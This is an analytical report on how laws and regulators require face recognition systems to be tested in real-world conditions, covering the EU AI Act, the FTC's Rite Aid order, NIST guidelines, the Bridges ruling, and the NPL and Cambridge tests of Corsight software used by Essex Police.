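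| Annex I, Section A: products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Outside Article 60 | Article 60 |
| Annex I, Section B: products such as cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | Outside Article 60 | New Article 60a, if the member state chooses to allow it |

A member state that wants to use Article 60a must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission before applying it. The vendor and the authority must agree on the plan, and silence does not count as agreement. The framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60, but not the one on reversible outputs, which would be hard for a vehicle to meet because a braking decision cannot be reversed after a collision. The Commission originally proposed written agreements with interested member states, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and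 real-world testing*. The testing rules in EU laws on medical devices and vehicle approval continue to apply.

The amendment also simplified the paperwork for regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator supervises a company's development and testing for a limited time. A company that runs a field test in a sandbox now includes its test plan in the overall sandbox plan. Each member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027.

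The change with the largest practical effect was the delay of the high-risk requirements, including Article 9, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from **2 December 2027** to Annex III systems and from **2 August 2028** to Annex I systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted to link the start date to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

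Article 60, which was not postponed, took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Vendors of Annex III systems were therefore allowed to test them in the field sixteen months before being required to test them at all. Until December 2027, a vendor can sell a face matching system without meeting Article 9, and once the system is on sale, Article 60's rules on consent and reversibility do not apply. Data protection law and the Act's prohibitions still apply, but a vendor that wants to sell quickly has little reason to apply for a field test.

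A vendor that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

### Assessment before sale

Once the high-risk requirements apply, a vendor must complete a conformity assessment before selling a system. For most Annex III uses, the vendor does this itself by checking its quality management and technical documentation against the Act. For products covered by Section A of Annex I, the vendor follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law.

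Article 43 has stricter rules for biometric systems, including remote face identification. These rules don't cover software that only confirms a claimed identity, such as a passport gate. The vendor can assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards officially recognised by the EU, or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

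Neither route requires evidence from the field. A notified body examines the vendor's documents and can get access to its test data. It can also demand further tests and, if the vendor's tests do not satisfy it, run its own. It could therefore insist on a trial in a station, but it could also approve the system based on laboratory results.

### Example: a face matching system in a railway station

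A vendor that wants to test a live face matching system at a station before selling it to the railway police must first check whether the test is legal. Article 5 bans live face identification in public places for law enforcement, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally authorise each use. Approval under Article 60 does not lift this ban. The vendor could argue that a test with only volunteers on the watchlist is not law enforcement, because nobody is looking for a suspect. That argument would be very hard to sustain if the watchlist also included real wanted people.

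The vendor then writes its plan, which might propose cameras at two entrances for three months, with 200 volunteers on the watchlist and police officers reviewing the alerts. The vendor signs an agreement with the police on who does what, sends the plan to the authority and registers the test in the non-public section.

Consent is the hardest requirement to meet. The volunteers can sign consent forms, but the cameras would also scan tens of thousands of passengers, and the vendor needs a large crowd to measure false alerts. The Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in the test, so the vendor could claim that commuters walking past are not subjects. This reading seems wrong to me, because the system compares their faces with the watchlist, and the law enforcement exception to consent would have little purpose if it did not cover such people.

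Under that exception, the police could scan the crowd without asking for consent, provided that the test had no negative effect on anyone. Stopping an innocent passenger after a false alert would be a negative effect, so officers could record whether they believed an alert but could act on it only if the person had volunteered. The test would cover the cameras, the crowd and the software, but only part of the police response. A railway company testing the system for its own security staff could not use the exception.

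The alternative is to reserve one entrance for people who have consented. If 200 people who weren't on the watchlist each walked past 20 times, the vendor would have 4,000 passes. The National Physical Laboratory expected Corsight's software, with 18,000 images, to produce one false alert in 5,700 passes. At that rate, the vendor should expect 0.7 false alerts, so it could easily see none and learn very little about the real rate.

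After the test, the vendor reports the outcomes to the authority. The vendor's technical documentation must contain all test reports, so it cannot lawfully leave out a bad field result when it applies for assessment. A vendor that expects a bad result can avoid having to disclose one by not running the field test.

### Whether field tests should be compulsory

The best reason to keep field tests optional is that they are experiments on people. An unfinished recruitment system could reject real applicants, and a duty to test would force every vendor to find people to try its product on, even if the product adds no new risk. Cost is another reason, and a small company without a customer may have no access to a station or a hospital. Field tests also add little for some software. For example, a program that scores typed applications receives much the same input from old files as from new ones.

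But once the system is on sale, more people will encounter it anyway, without Article 60's rights to refuse and withdraw. An optional test doesn't protect them if the provider skips it. The risk to participants is a reason for strict conditions, which could apply to compulsory tests as well as voluntary ones. Laboratory results are also a poor substitute for real-world tests of live face matching, since NEC's system scored lower on British streets than in the laboratory.

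The cost argument is stronger, but it justifies a narrower duty to test rather than none. Legislators could have required field tests only for systems that depend heavily on their physical surroundings, such as remote face identification, and let the vendor run them with its first customer. *Testbed Europe* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, makes a different criticism. It describes the Act as "a space for perpetual experimentation" and argues that this makes the rules less stable.

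### Tests and guidance so far

Outsiders cannot easily find out how many companies have used Article 60, because it has applied only since August 2026 and the register entries are closed to the public by default. Most public guidance is about sandboxes. Spain started its sandbox early, and its AI regulator, AESIA, drew on it for guidelines on complying with the Act, published in December 2025 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* explains that companies can run supervised field tests within a sandbox.

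The Commission adopted common rules for sandboxes on 10 November 2026. According to their recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), completing a sandbox is not an approval to sell the system and creates no presumption that it complies with the Act. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities should nevertheless take the sandbox's exit report "positively" into account, so a successful field test could speed up the assessment. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported that member states also agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general on 4 December, including temporary exemptions from some legal requirements.

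## Specifying the conditions of the test

Before a legally required test, someone must decide which conditions it will reproduce. Most laws describe these conditions in a single phrase and leave the details to whoever writes the test plan. The phrases vary in how much they specify about the place, the users, the population, the workload and any adversary trying to defeat the system.

### How the laws describe the conditions

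| Rule | Phrase | What it specifies | What it leaves to the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's face recognition law | "operational conditions" | Loosely, the place: the agency's own context of use | Users, population, workload, adversary |
| US weapons statute | "realistic combat conditions" | Typical military users and, by implication, an enemy | Place, workload, type of enemy |
| US rule on retinal diagnostic software | "anticipated conditions of use" | Users and cameras, whose effect on the results the trial must measure | Choice of clinics, workload |
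| Automated vehicle rules | "operational design domain" | The roads, speeds and weather that the maker chose | Which parts of the domain to try, and in what traffic |
| EU AI Act | "real-world conditions" | A place outside a laboratory or simulation | Nearly everything else, in a plan that the regulator approves |

The legal wording for weapons is the most demanding. Under the definition reproduced by PolicyRisk, testers must find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users", so a good result with the manufacturer's engineers operating it would not be enough. A related section, in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, excludes assessments that rely only on computer models, simulations or documents. The Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) set many of the remaining conditions. Its guidance, *Realistic Operational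 Conditions*, calls for a wartime pace of operations, typical operators and maintenance crews, equipment representative of the production version, and a realistic threat. Each test plan must also explain the choice of site.

Only the weapons rules treat an adversary as a normal part of the setting, although people also try to evade civilian systems. For example, a shoplifter who knows about a camera can pull down a cap to hide their face.

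The device wording gives the vendor more influence, because the vendor anticipates most of the conditions of use. Rules in the eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations, limit that influence. For software that screens photographs of the eye for disease, the vendor must measure how much the results vary with the user and the camera, and must test whether its training programme changes how well users perform. The label must describe the patients and the clinical environment in the trial, so a clinic can check whether they resemble its own. A neighbouring rule, for a device that detects squints, also requires "a representative patient population and clinical setting". Another device rule requires enough cases to estimate accuracy separately for each important group of patients.

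A vehicle's operational design domain may be much narrower than its owner would like, but this matters less if the vehicle will not drive itself outside the domain. A shop camera, by contrast, normally keeps raising alerts after dark even if nobody tested it in the dark.

### The Rite Aid order

The most detailed description of test conditions for face matching comes from a settlement with a private company. Washington State's duty to test covers only government agencies, and a headline in The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026), a story about shopping, calls the technology "virtually unregulated" there. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can still act against businesses whose practices it considers unfair.

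In December 2023, the FTC (2023) sued the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a system it had used until 2020 to recognise suspected shoplifters. According to the complaint, Rite Aid had put at least tens of thousands of people on its watchlist, often using poor-quality pictures, such as stills from security video and photographs of images on a monitor. When the software found a match, it sent the two matching pictures to employees' phones, usually without a similarity score. For most people on the list, the alert included instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

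The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy before deploying it. Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor for test results, and the vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. The company ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure how often the alerts were wrong. An internal presentation after the pilot argued for expanding the programme and listed "media attention and customer acceptance" as the one risk. Rite Aid later switched to a second vendor, again without asking for evidence of accuracy.

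Even a small test would probably have revealed some of the problems. One picture that Rite Aid employees in the Bronx added in May 2020 set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Another picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 stores. In one case, employees stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl after a false match. Staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts between December 2019 and July 2020, so Rite Aid couldn't work out its false alert rate afterwards either.

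These remain allegations, because Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying them. Alder, of The HIPAA Journal, quotes the company's reply that it "fundamentally" disagreed. The company also said it had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores and had ended it before the investigation began. The FTC put the number of stores in the hundreds. Even a pilot can harm people, and it is the obvious time to measure errors.

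A federal judge approved the FTC's settlement with Rite Aid on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued the resulting order on 5 March, according to its *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. Rite Aid must conduct a documented test before it deploys other biometric surveillance, such as voice recognition, or face recognition after the ban, and must repeat the test at least once every twelve months.

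Rite Aid must test the system under conditions that "materially replicate" those in which it actually uses the system. It must take into account the factors that affect the accuracy of that type of system, how faces or voices are captured, and the roles of the operators. "Actually used" is a stricter standard than "anticipated". Before the first deployment, Rite Aid would have to base the test conditions on its plans, but for the yearly tests it could compare the test conditions with those in its stores.

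A separate yearly risk assessment covers many of the details a test plan needs. Rite Aid must review the exact models of its cameras, their positions in the store, the demographics of the surrounding area, the hours of operation, staff training, and what staff are likely to do after a wrong alert.

The test must measure the rate of wrong outputs, identify their causes and check for statistically significant differences between demographic groups. Where they can, testers must verify outputs against other evidence, such as a person's identity card. The order sets no maximum error rate, and the testing clause does not require an outside tester. However, Rite Aid may not use a system without reliable scientific evidence that its outputs are likely to be accurate. It must also stop using a system if it has reason to believe that wrong outputs risk serious harm to customers and its changes have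 not substantially removed the risk.

Rite Aid must get express consent from everyone whose biometric data it uses in the test, which makes the other requirements harder to meet. A camera at the door scans every customer, so the company would have to close a store or reserve an entrance for people who had agreed to take part. Either would make the test less like a normal day.

Rite Aid will probably never run such a test. The Washington Examiner's *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide* (2025) reported that the chain had shut its last stores that October, when the ban had more than three years left. The order is now useful mainly as a model for other contracts and laws.

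### NIST's clause for identity checks

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-63-4, 2025) contain a similar clause for services that check who people are before giving them an online account, for example by comparing a selfie with the photograph on a driving licence. A service that uses biometrics must assess its accuracy and its effects on different groups in conditions "substantially similar to the operational environment and user base".

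The user base includes the devices people are expected to use. Testing only with new phones would not meet this requirement if many applicants have old phones with scratched lenses. Real users may take part in the assessment only if they volunteer.

Unlike Washington's law and the Rite Aid order, the guidelines also set limits on errors. When a service compares a person with one photograph, it may wrongly accept at most 1 in 10,000 impostors and wrongly reject at most 1 in 100 genuine applicants. When it searches a whole database, for instance to find people who have already registered under another name, at most 1 in 1,000 searches may return the wrong person. Accuracy for any demographic group can be at most 25% worse than for the population overall.

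For database searches, the test database must be at least 90% of the size of the real or intended one. A much smaller database would produce fewer false matches and make the system look more accurate than it is. At 90%, the error is small. A measured false match rate of 1 in 1,000 would become about 1 in 900 with the full database. The same rule could apply to any test of a watchlist camera.

Independent laboratories must periodically test the algorithms, but the service can carry out the assessment in realistic conditions itself. Washington's law divides the work similarly. NIST requires services to publish the results of both algorithm tests and operational tests, at least in summary. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the NIST guidelines, has published criteria for the new version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria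 for latest NIST revision*.

The clause applies to the initial identity check but not to later logins. In its companion volume on logging in, NIST sets the same limit of 1 in 10,000 for false matches and requires tests under the ISO/IEC standard. It does not require the test conditions to resemble actual use, although people will often log in with the same phones and in the same bad light as during the initial check.

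### What to write down before the test

None of these texts is detailed enough to serve as a test plan. The tester should write down the conditions before seeing any results, or they may be tempted to dismiss a bad session as unusual or pick the threshold that looks best. iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Evaluation methodology for environmental influence in biometric system performance* covers how to define, measure and record the physical conditions. It distinguishes a reference environment, used for staged tests, from the target environments.

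The table gives an example for an imaginary pharmacy with one entrance and 1,500 visitors a day.

| Condition | Entry in the test plan |
|---|---|
| Site | Main entrance, with glass doors facing west |
| Lighting | Sessions at midday, at sunset with the sun behind arriving customers, and after dark; light measured at face height every hour |
| Camera | Model, lens, resolution and frame rate; mounted 2.6 metres up |
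| Distance | Faces 2 to 5 metres from the camera |
| Crowd | A quiet weekday morning, and a Saturday afternoon when people arrive in groups |
| Reference images | The store's usual mix: 70% stills from security video, 30% phone photographs |
| Watchlist size | 5,000 images, the number expected in a year, rather than the present 2,000 |
| Match threshold | 0.70, fixed before the first session |
| Software version | Version number and settings, with automatic updates off |
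| Operators | The guards normally on shift, with their usual training and other duties |
| After an alert | A guard compares the two pictures, asks a colleague to check, then approaches the person or dismisses the alert; the guard records each step |

The size of the watchlist is easy to overlook. Suppose that, with 2,000 images, the system wrongly flags 0.1% of visitors, or 1.5 people a day. With 5,000 images, it would flag nearly four:

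1,500 × 0.001 × (5,000 ÷ 2,000) = 3.75

How often the store confronts an innocent customer depends on the guards. If they wrongly accept one false alert in three, it will happen more than once a day. If they accept one in twenty, it will happen about once every five days. A test that counted only the alerts would give the same result in both cases.

At a staffed checkpoint, such as the entrance to a government building, people stop one at a time about a metre from the camera, so distance and lighting vary less. But the test plan should include a long queue, because a guard with forty people waiting may check an alert less carefully than a guard with two.

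### Common errors in setting the conditions

Testers can easily end up testing a system only in good conditions, because they prefer to work in daylight and fine weather. In Rite Aid's case, an employee told the vendor that the cameras did not adjust to changes in daylight, and that many of the crimes happened at night, when the images were worst. A test at noon would have missed this problem, and so would an average over the whole day. If a system recognises 95% of volunteers on 900 daytime passes and 50% on 100 night passes, its overall score is still 90.5%. Testers should therefore report the results for each condition separately.

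A test that leaves out the human operator misses errors people make when they act on the system's output. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog essay, describes how staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London ordered a man to leave and took away his shopping. The system had raised an alert about somebody else, and the staff approached the wrong person. Sainsbury's replied that the technology was not at fault. That may be true, and a test of the software alone could have recorded the alert as a success.

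Operators may also act more forcefully than their instructions allow. According to the FTC, Rite Aid employees who received instructions with an alert to observe a person or offer customer service more often recorded asking the person to leave. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) links wrongful arrests to police officers who treated possible matches as grounds for arrest when they should have investigated them as leads.

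The choice of participants can also distort the result. A company's own employees are easy to recruit, but they are all of working age and may glance at the camera because they know where it is. The store also needs volunteers who are older, who use wheelchairs, and who belong to the ethnic groups that shop there. The average for the whole chain may be a poor guide to which groups those are. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Volunteers' reference pictures should also resemble those the system will use in practice, because a recent portrait is much easier to match than a blurred still taken months earlier.

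Finally, the tester can define the conditions so narrowly that most real use falls outside them. Rite Aid's policy required watchlist pictures with even lighting, a neutral expression and no glasses, but an employee reported that most of the pictures its face recognition cameras captured for the list were inadequate. If the company had tested the software with pictures that met the policy, it would have obtained a good result that did not apply to the system it was using. Washington's rule on following the developer's guidance creates the same risk.

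The tester can check whether the planned conditions cover real use by comparing them with a normal week at the site. If only 60% of visits fall within the planned lighting, distance and crowding, the tester should widen the test, or the store should switch the system off for the other 40%.

### Realism, repeatability and risk to bystanders

A more realistic test is usually harder to repeat and more dangerous for bystanders. In a closed store, testers can send the same volunteer past the camera ten times with a cap and ten times without, and measure how much difference the cap makes. They can't do this reliably on a busy Saturday, when the light and the crowd keep changing. If they record the live session, they can run the next version of the software on the same video, but this tests only the software, and the store has to keep footage of its customers' faces.

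The danger to bystanders comes mostly from what staff do after an alert. A store can avoid most of this danger by first running the system with alerts sent only to the testers. They can then measure false alerts in a real crowd without guards stopping anyone. The testers can then assess the guards separately by sending volunteers through the entrance and mixing correct alerts with deliberately wrong ones. Guards who know about the test will probably take more care than usual, so the test is likely to underestimate their usual error rate.

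This makes the test somewhat less realistic, but the loss is acceptable. The tester mainly needs to know whether a guard would have accepted a false alert, and can learn this without letting the guard throw out an innocent customer. Volunteers can play the customer if the test also has to cover the conversation at the door, including whether asking for identification corrects the mistake.

A silent test still scans everyone who walks in, so the Rite Aid order would prohibit it unless every customer agreed. The EU's consent rules would probably have the same effect for a store. The tester would then have to recruit the crowd as well as the people on the watchlist, which favours a larger staged test over a small one on a normal trading day. Where the law allows testers to scan the public, volunteers can walk through a real crowd, as they did in the British police trials.

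## Running a field test of live face matching: the British police trials

No British statute expressly requires the police to test face matching in operational conditions. The closest duty comes from a 2020 court ruling on the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and ages. Police bodies have since commissioned two tests of software from the company Corsight, both at a match threshold of 55. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 89% in one test and about 51% in the other.

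### The duty to check for bias

South Wales Police scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, in December 2017 and again at a protest in March 2018. Bridges sued, arguing among other things that the force had ignored the risk that its software, made by NEC, misidentified some groups more often than others. The High Court dismissed the case in 2019, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020).

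The High Court had seen "an air of unreality" in the equality argument, because nobody had recognised a potential for discrimination when the trial began. The Court of Appeal considered it "a serious issue of public concern". Under section 149 of the Act, a public authority must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Earlier cases had established that the authority must do this rigorously and keep doing it, and cannot delegate it. The judges added that an authority without the relevant information has a duty to acquire it. A force that has never looked for bias therefore can't defend itself by saying that it has no evidence of any. *Bridges v South Wales Police PSED reflections* (Goulding, 2021), a set of slides by a lawyer at the civil liberties group Liberty, describes relying on such a defence as putting the "cart before the horse".

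The history of the duty supports this reading. Parliament created its forerunner after the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which examined how the police had handled the murder of a Black teenager. Lawmakers wanted public bodies to look for problems in advance instead of waiting for someone to prove wrongdoing. *PSED* (Goudie, 2020) explains that a policy can look neutral to the authority that adopts it and still affect some groups more than others.

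NEC, citing commercial confidentiality, had refused to reveal details of its software that an expert would have needed to check it for bias. The judges accepted that the refusal might be understandable, but it did not release the police from their own duty. A force in this position can buy from a more open vendor or arrange a test that needs no access to the software's internals.

*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) describes the underlying question as whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing. The court put that burden on the government, which seems right, since a passer-by cannot test a watchlist camera on hundreds of volunteers.

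The judges did not find that NEC's software was biased. They treated the equality duty as one of process rather than outcome, so once a force has considered the evidence rigorously, it can decide how much weight to give it. The ruling doesn't prescribe a field test, an outside tester or a maximum error rate. The duty does not normally apply to shops. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, has since suggested a false positive identification rate (FPIR) below 1 in 1,000 in most situations.

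### How the National Physical Laboratory ran its test

In August 2021, the Metropolitan Police obtained government funding for a test. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) collected the data in July and August 2022, using five deployments that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were running anyway. According to Mansfield and a later NPL report, the method had eight steps.

1. NPL recruited 401 people aged 12 to 76, mostly through agencies that supply film extras. Police cadets provided the under-18s. The group included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people. (The first report counted 405 participants in all.)
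2. Staff photographed each participant in the style of a police custody picture, with even lighting, a plain grey background and the face square to the camera.
3. They told participants to walk normally. Nobody had to look at the camera, but nobody was supposed to look down at a phone. Participants could walk in pairs and talk, and there was no rule about hats or sunglasses.
4. Each participant walked through the cameras' field of view about ten times, and staff scanned a barcode on their badge after each walk. This produced 3,988 logged walks.
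5. The police ran their live operation with their usual watchlist, which left out the participants so that they would not set off alerts. NPL kept the video.
6. NPL built a much larger watchlist from about 180,000 "filler" images, which were custody photographs of some 116,000 other people. It chose equal numbers of men and women from each of the three ethnic groups.
7. It then ran the video through the software twice. In one run the watchlist included the participants, so every walk should have produced a match, and the share that did gave the TPIR. In the other run the list held only filler images, so any match to a participant was false, which gave the FPIR.
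8. For the Corsight test, it calculated a rate for each person and averaged those rates for each demographic group.

Running the video twice gives both error rates from the same walks and requires only working software from the vendor. The watchlist is about twenty times larger than any the police had used by then, which makes false alerts common enough to count.

About 132,000 members of the public also walked past. They blocked the cameras' view and gave the software a realistic workload, but NPL discarded their matches because it did not know who they were. The false alert rate is therefore based on only 401 people.

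Some conditions differed from normal police work. Every day was bright and sunny, so NPL could not measure the effect of weather. Nobody adjusted the settings as the light changed, and the saved video was compressed, which may have made recognition slightly harder. The photographs probably made it easier, because NPL used pictures from the same day as the walks, whereas police may have only a picture that is several years old.

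### Replaying the footage for Corsight

NPL later ran the same video through Corsight's Apollo 4, which Essex Police uses, and published its report in March 2026. National policing bodies commissioned the work, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. NPL classed the test as a technology evaluation, and none of the footage, cameras or watchlists came from Essex.

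Reusing the video lets testers compare two products on identical walks. At the thresholds NPL used for its main results, both had a TPIR of 89%. NEC's software had an FPIR of about 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 images on the watchlist, and Corsight's had about 1 in 5,700 with 18,000. Corsight's software could therefore search a list nearly twice as long with roughly the same rate of false alerts, but both figures come from so few false alerts that the difference may be due to chance.

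Results for Corsight at threshold 55 varied between deployments:

| Deployment in 2022 | Crowd (estimate) | Participants | Logged walks | TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street, 7 July | 24,000 | 71 | 706 | 84.2% |
| Oxford Street, 14 July | 35,000 | 60 | 600 | 91.0% |
| Oxford Street, 16 July | 38,000 | 89 | 890 | 85.4% |
| Piccadilly Circus, 28 July | 28,000 | 136 | 1,350 | 93.3% |
| Queen Street, Cardiff, 13 August | 7,000 | 45 | 442 | 91.2% |

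This variation was statistically significant, so chance alone would rarely produce it. It was also slightly larger than the variation between demographic groups. The two are hard to separate because more Black participants attended at Piccadilly Circus, where TPIR was highest, than on the other dates. Some of the apparent advantage for Black participants may therefore come from the site.

The figure of 1 in 5,700 is uncertain because NPL scaled it down from only seven false alerts with the full list. NPL's group averages imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, whom the software wrongly matched on about half of her ten walks. The rate would have been less than a third as high without her, and much higher if the test had included more people like her.

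At threshold 55, the differences between groups in correct and false matches were not statistically significant. NPL called the software equitable at this setting but acknowledged that seven false alerts were too few to reveal a demographic difference.

At threshold 50, there were 21 false alerts, and the difference between groups was significant. The group averages imply that 19 of the alerts involved Black people, who made up 28% of participants. None involved White participants. For Black women, the expected FPIR with a list of 18,000 images was 0.267%, or about 1 in 375, well above the College of Policing's figure. NPL therefore judged the software not equitable at threshold 50 with a list of that size.

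With 1,800 images, the same software passed at the same threshold because the rate for Black women fell to about 1 in 3,700. That rate is a reasonable way to judge how often an innocent person will face a police officer. But a shorter list reduces false alerts for everyone in the same proportion, so Black women would still account for most of them. "Equitable" here means that the worst-affected group has few false alerts, not that every group has the same rate.

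### The Cambridge experiment

Essex Police also commissioned a live test from the University of Cambridge. In February 2025, 188 actors of different ages, sexes and ethnicities walked past the force's own cameras (Jennings, 2026, *Equality impact assessment*). Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that the cameras were on marked police vans during a live deployment in Chelmsford. Of the two Corsight tests, this one was closer to an operational test because it used the deployer's equipment in a place where the deployer works.

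At threshold 55, the system correctly identified only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. Jennings puts the racial gap at about ten more correct identifications per 100 Black people than per 100 White people.

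Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender walking past the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black. This harm differs from a false stop because the people affected are on the watchlist, but it means the police catch wanted Black people more often than equally wanted people of other ethnicities. If officers then treat the arrest figures as a guide to who commits crime, the disparity could affect who is put on later watchlists.

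False alerts were also rare in the Cambridge test. The police account, Jennings's summary, reports no disparity in incorrect identifications and omits details that Wilding and Booth found. Four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample, and the Cambridge researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If everyone had the same risk, four or more of the six would be Black only about 4% of the time. Six cases are weak evidence for any conclusion, but the disparity is in the same direction as in NPL's results at threshold 50.

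### Why the two results differ

Threshold, watchlist size and chance do not explain the gap of nearly 40 percentage points. Both tests used a threshold of 55, and the size of the watchlist hardly affects TPIR. Chance would normally shift a result from 188 people by a few points, and even on NPL's worst day TPIR was 84%.

The photographs could explain part of the gap. NPL's participants had the same, or nearly the same, hair, beard and glasses in the picture as on the street. If the Cambridge actors' pictures were older or of lower quality, their faces would have been harder to match. The season may also have mattered, because NPL filmed in bright summer weather and the Cambridge actors walked in February, when the light is poorer and people wear hoods and scarves. The Cambridge researchers examined whether covered faces accounted for the demographic differences.

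The equipment is another possible explanation. A live system has to decide within seconds. Mansfield explains that when the street is crowded, it may have to process fewer faces in each frame of video, or fewer frames. NPL kept the crowd in its footage to reproduce this workload, but a computer in a laboratory may handle it better than one in a van. The vans' cameras, lenses and mounting height also differ from those in London and Cardiff.

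In October 2024, an Essex Police deployment in Southend produced five alerts, one of them false. The force later replayed the video at a threshold of 40 instead of 55 and got four more alerts, all for people who appeared to be on the watchlist, although staff could not confirm this. If they were, the system had found four wanted people at 55 and missed four. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 40 to 55 lowered TPIR only from 95% to 89%. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but the Southend result, which comes from real police photographs and an ordinary deployment, is much closer to Cambridge's figure than to NPL's.

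If the Cambridge video still exists, researchers could separate these causes by running it through the software offline, with the original photographs, as NPL did. A TPIR near 89% would point to the computer or settings in the van, and one near 50% to the images. In the second case, the researchers could then replace the actors' photographs with better ones to see how much the result improved. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the county's data ethics committee suggested a similar but simpler approach, advising the force to bring the two teams together and ask them to explain the difference.

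Until somebody does this, Cambridge's figure is the better guide to how many wanted people the Essex system misses, and NPL's test is the better way to compare products. The two studies disagree less about ethnicity than their headline findings suggest. Black men had the highest TPIR in NPL's test as well, at 94%, and White men the lowest, at 86%. But the overall gap between Black and White participants was about three percentage points in NPL's test, compared with ten in Cambridge's.

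The Cambridge researchers suggested that the force could safely lower the threshold. Essex Police states on its website that doing so may reduce bias in correct identifications. NPL's figures do not support this, because the gap in correct identifications between Black and White participants was 3.2 points at both threshold 55 and threshold 40. Lowering the threshold to 40 also raised the FPIR for Black women to 10% with the full watchlist.

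### From procurement to the pause

Essex Police began using the system in August 2024, before either study. The force's evidence at the time came mainly from the vendor, which had supplied results from two US government tests. In NIST's test, the false match rate was highest for Black women, at 0.0011, and lowest for White women, at 0.0005. The first rate is more than twice the second, but Jennings presents the difference of 0.0006 as proof of fairness. In the other test, a 2022 trial by the Department of Homeland Security, the software correctly identified 99.8% of people.

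In July 2024, the force ran a two-day acceptance test with its own officers and recorded no false alerts at threshold 45. The campaign group Big Brother Watch therefore went slightly too far when it accused the force of deploying a system that it "had not even tested". But the force had no national standard to follow, and its test involved too few people to reveal a difference between ethnic groups. Its paperwork was also weak. According to Biometric Update, the force promised in an earlier equality assessment to use a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure from NPL's test of NEC's software, which uses a different scale.

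Three false alerts followed within nine days in August 2025:

| Date | Watchlist picture | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | 1.9 kB, so small that the system should have rejected it | Not given |
| 23 August | 9 kB, which Jennings calls reasonable quality | 55.19 |
| 26 August | 216 kB, a side view of a missing child | 75.46 |

The last case is the most informative. NPL recorded no false alerts with a score above 61, even with 180,000 images, so a score of 75 would have seemed almost certain to be correct. But NPL's watchlist consisted of custody photographs, which the police standard requires to be taken with the face square to the camera. Its test is therefore little guide to how the system handles a picture like this one, which police will sometimes have to use when a child is missing. The force's website attributes all of its false alerts to poor-quality images. Jennings's account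 of the last two doesn't fit that explanation, unless a sharp picture taken from the wrong angle counts as poor quality.

The force suspended deployments on 26 August and has given two reasons, both of which may be true. Jennings links the pause first to the three false alerts, while Essex Police's public summary, *Live Facial Recognition*, links it to the Cambridge findings. The public learned of the pause in March 2026, when the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published an audit of the force.

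### The vendor's update and the restart

Corsight changed the system to reject watchlist pictures in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. A face on the live video must now measure 60 pixels, up from 50, before the software tries to recognise it. These changes should reduce false alerts from small or blurred pictures, but they would not prevent false alerts from a large picture of a face seen from the side.

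The vendor also told Essex Police that it had altered the algorithm to reduce the demographic disparity and was working on further improvements. The force reported this without giving any measurements. The statement may be accurate, but under the *Bridges* ruling a force cannot rely on such an assurance alone. Updating the algorithm also makes both teams' test results less applicable to the system in use.

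The force asked Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, how to interpret NPL's results. He advised against a threshold below 50 unless circumstances were exceptional, and against one above 55 because it would miss too many offenders. A threshold of 51 would raise correct identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alerts by 0.23 points, but Taylor thought the change was "not necessarily worth" it.

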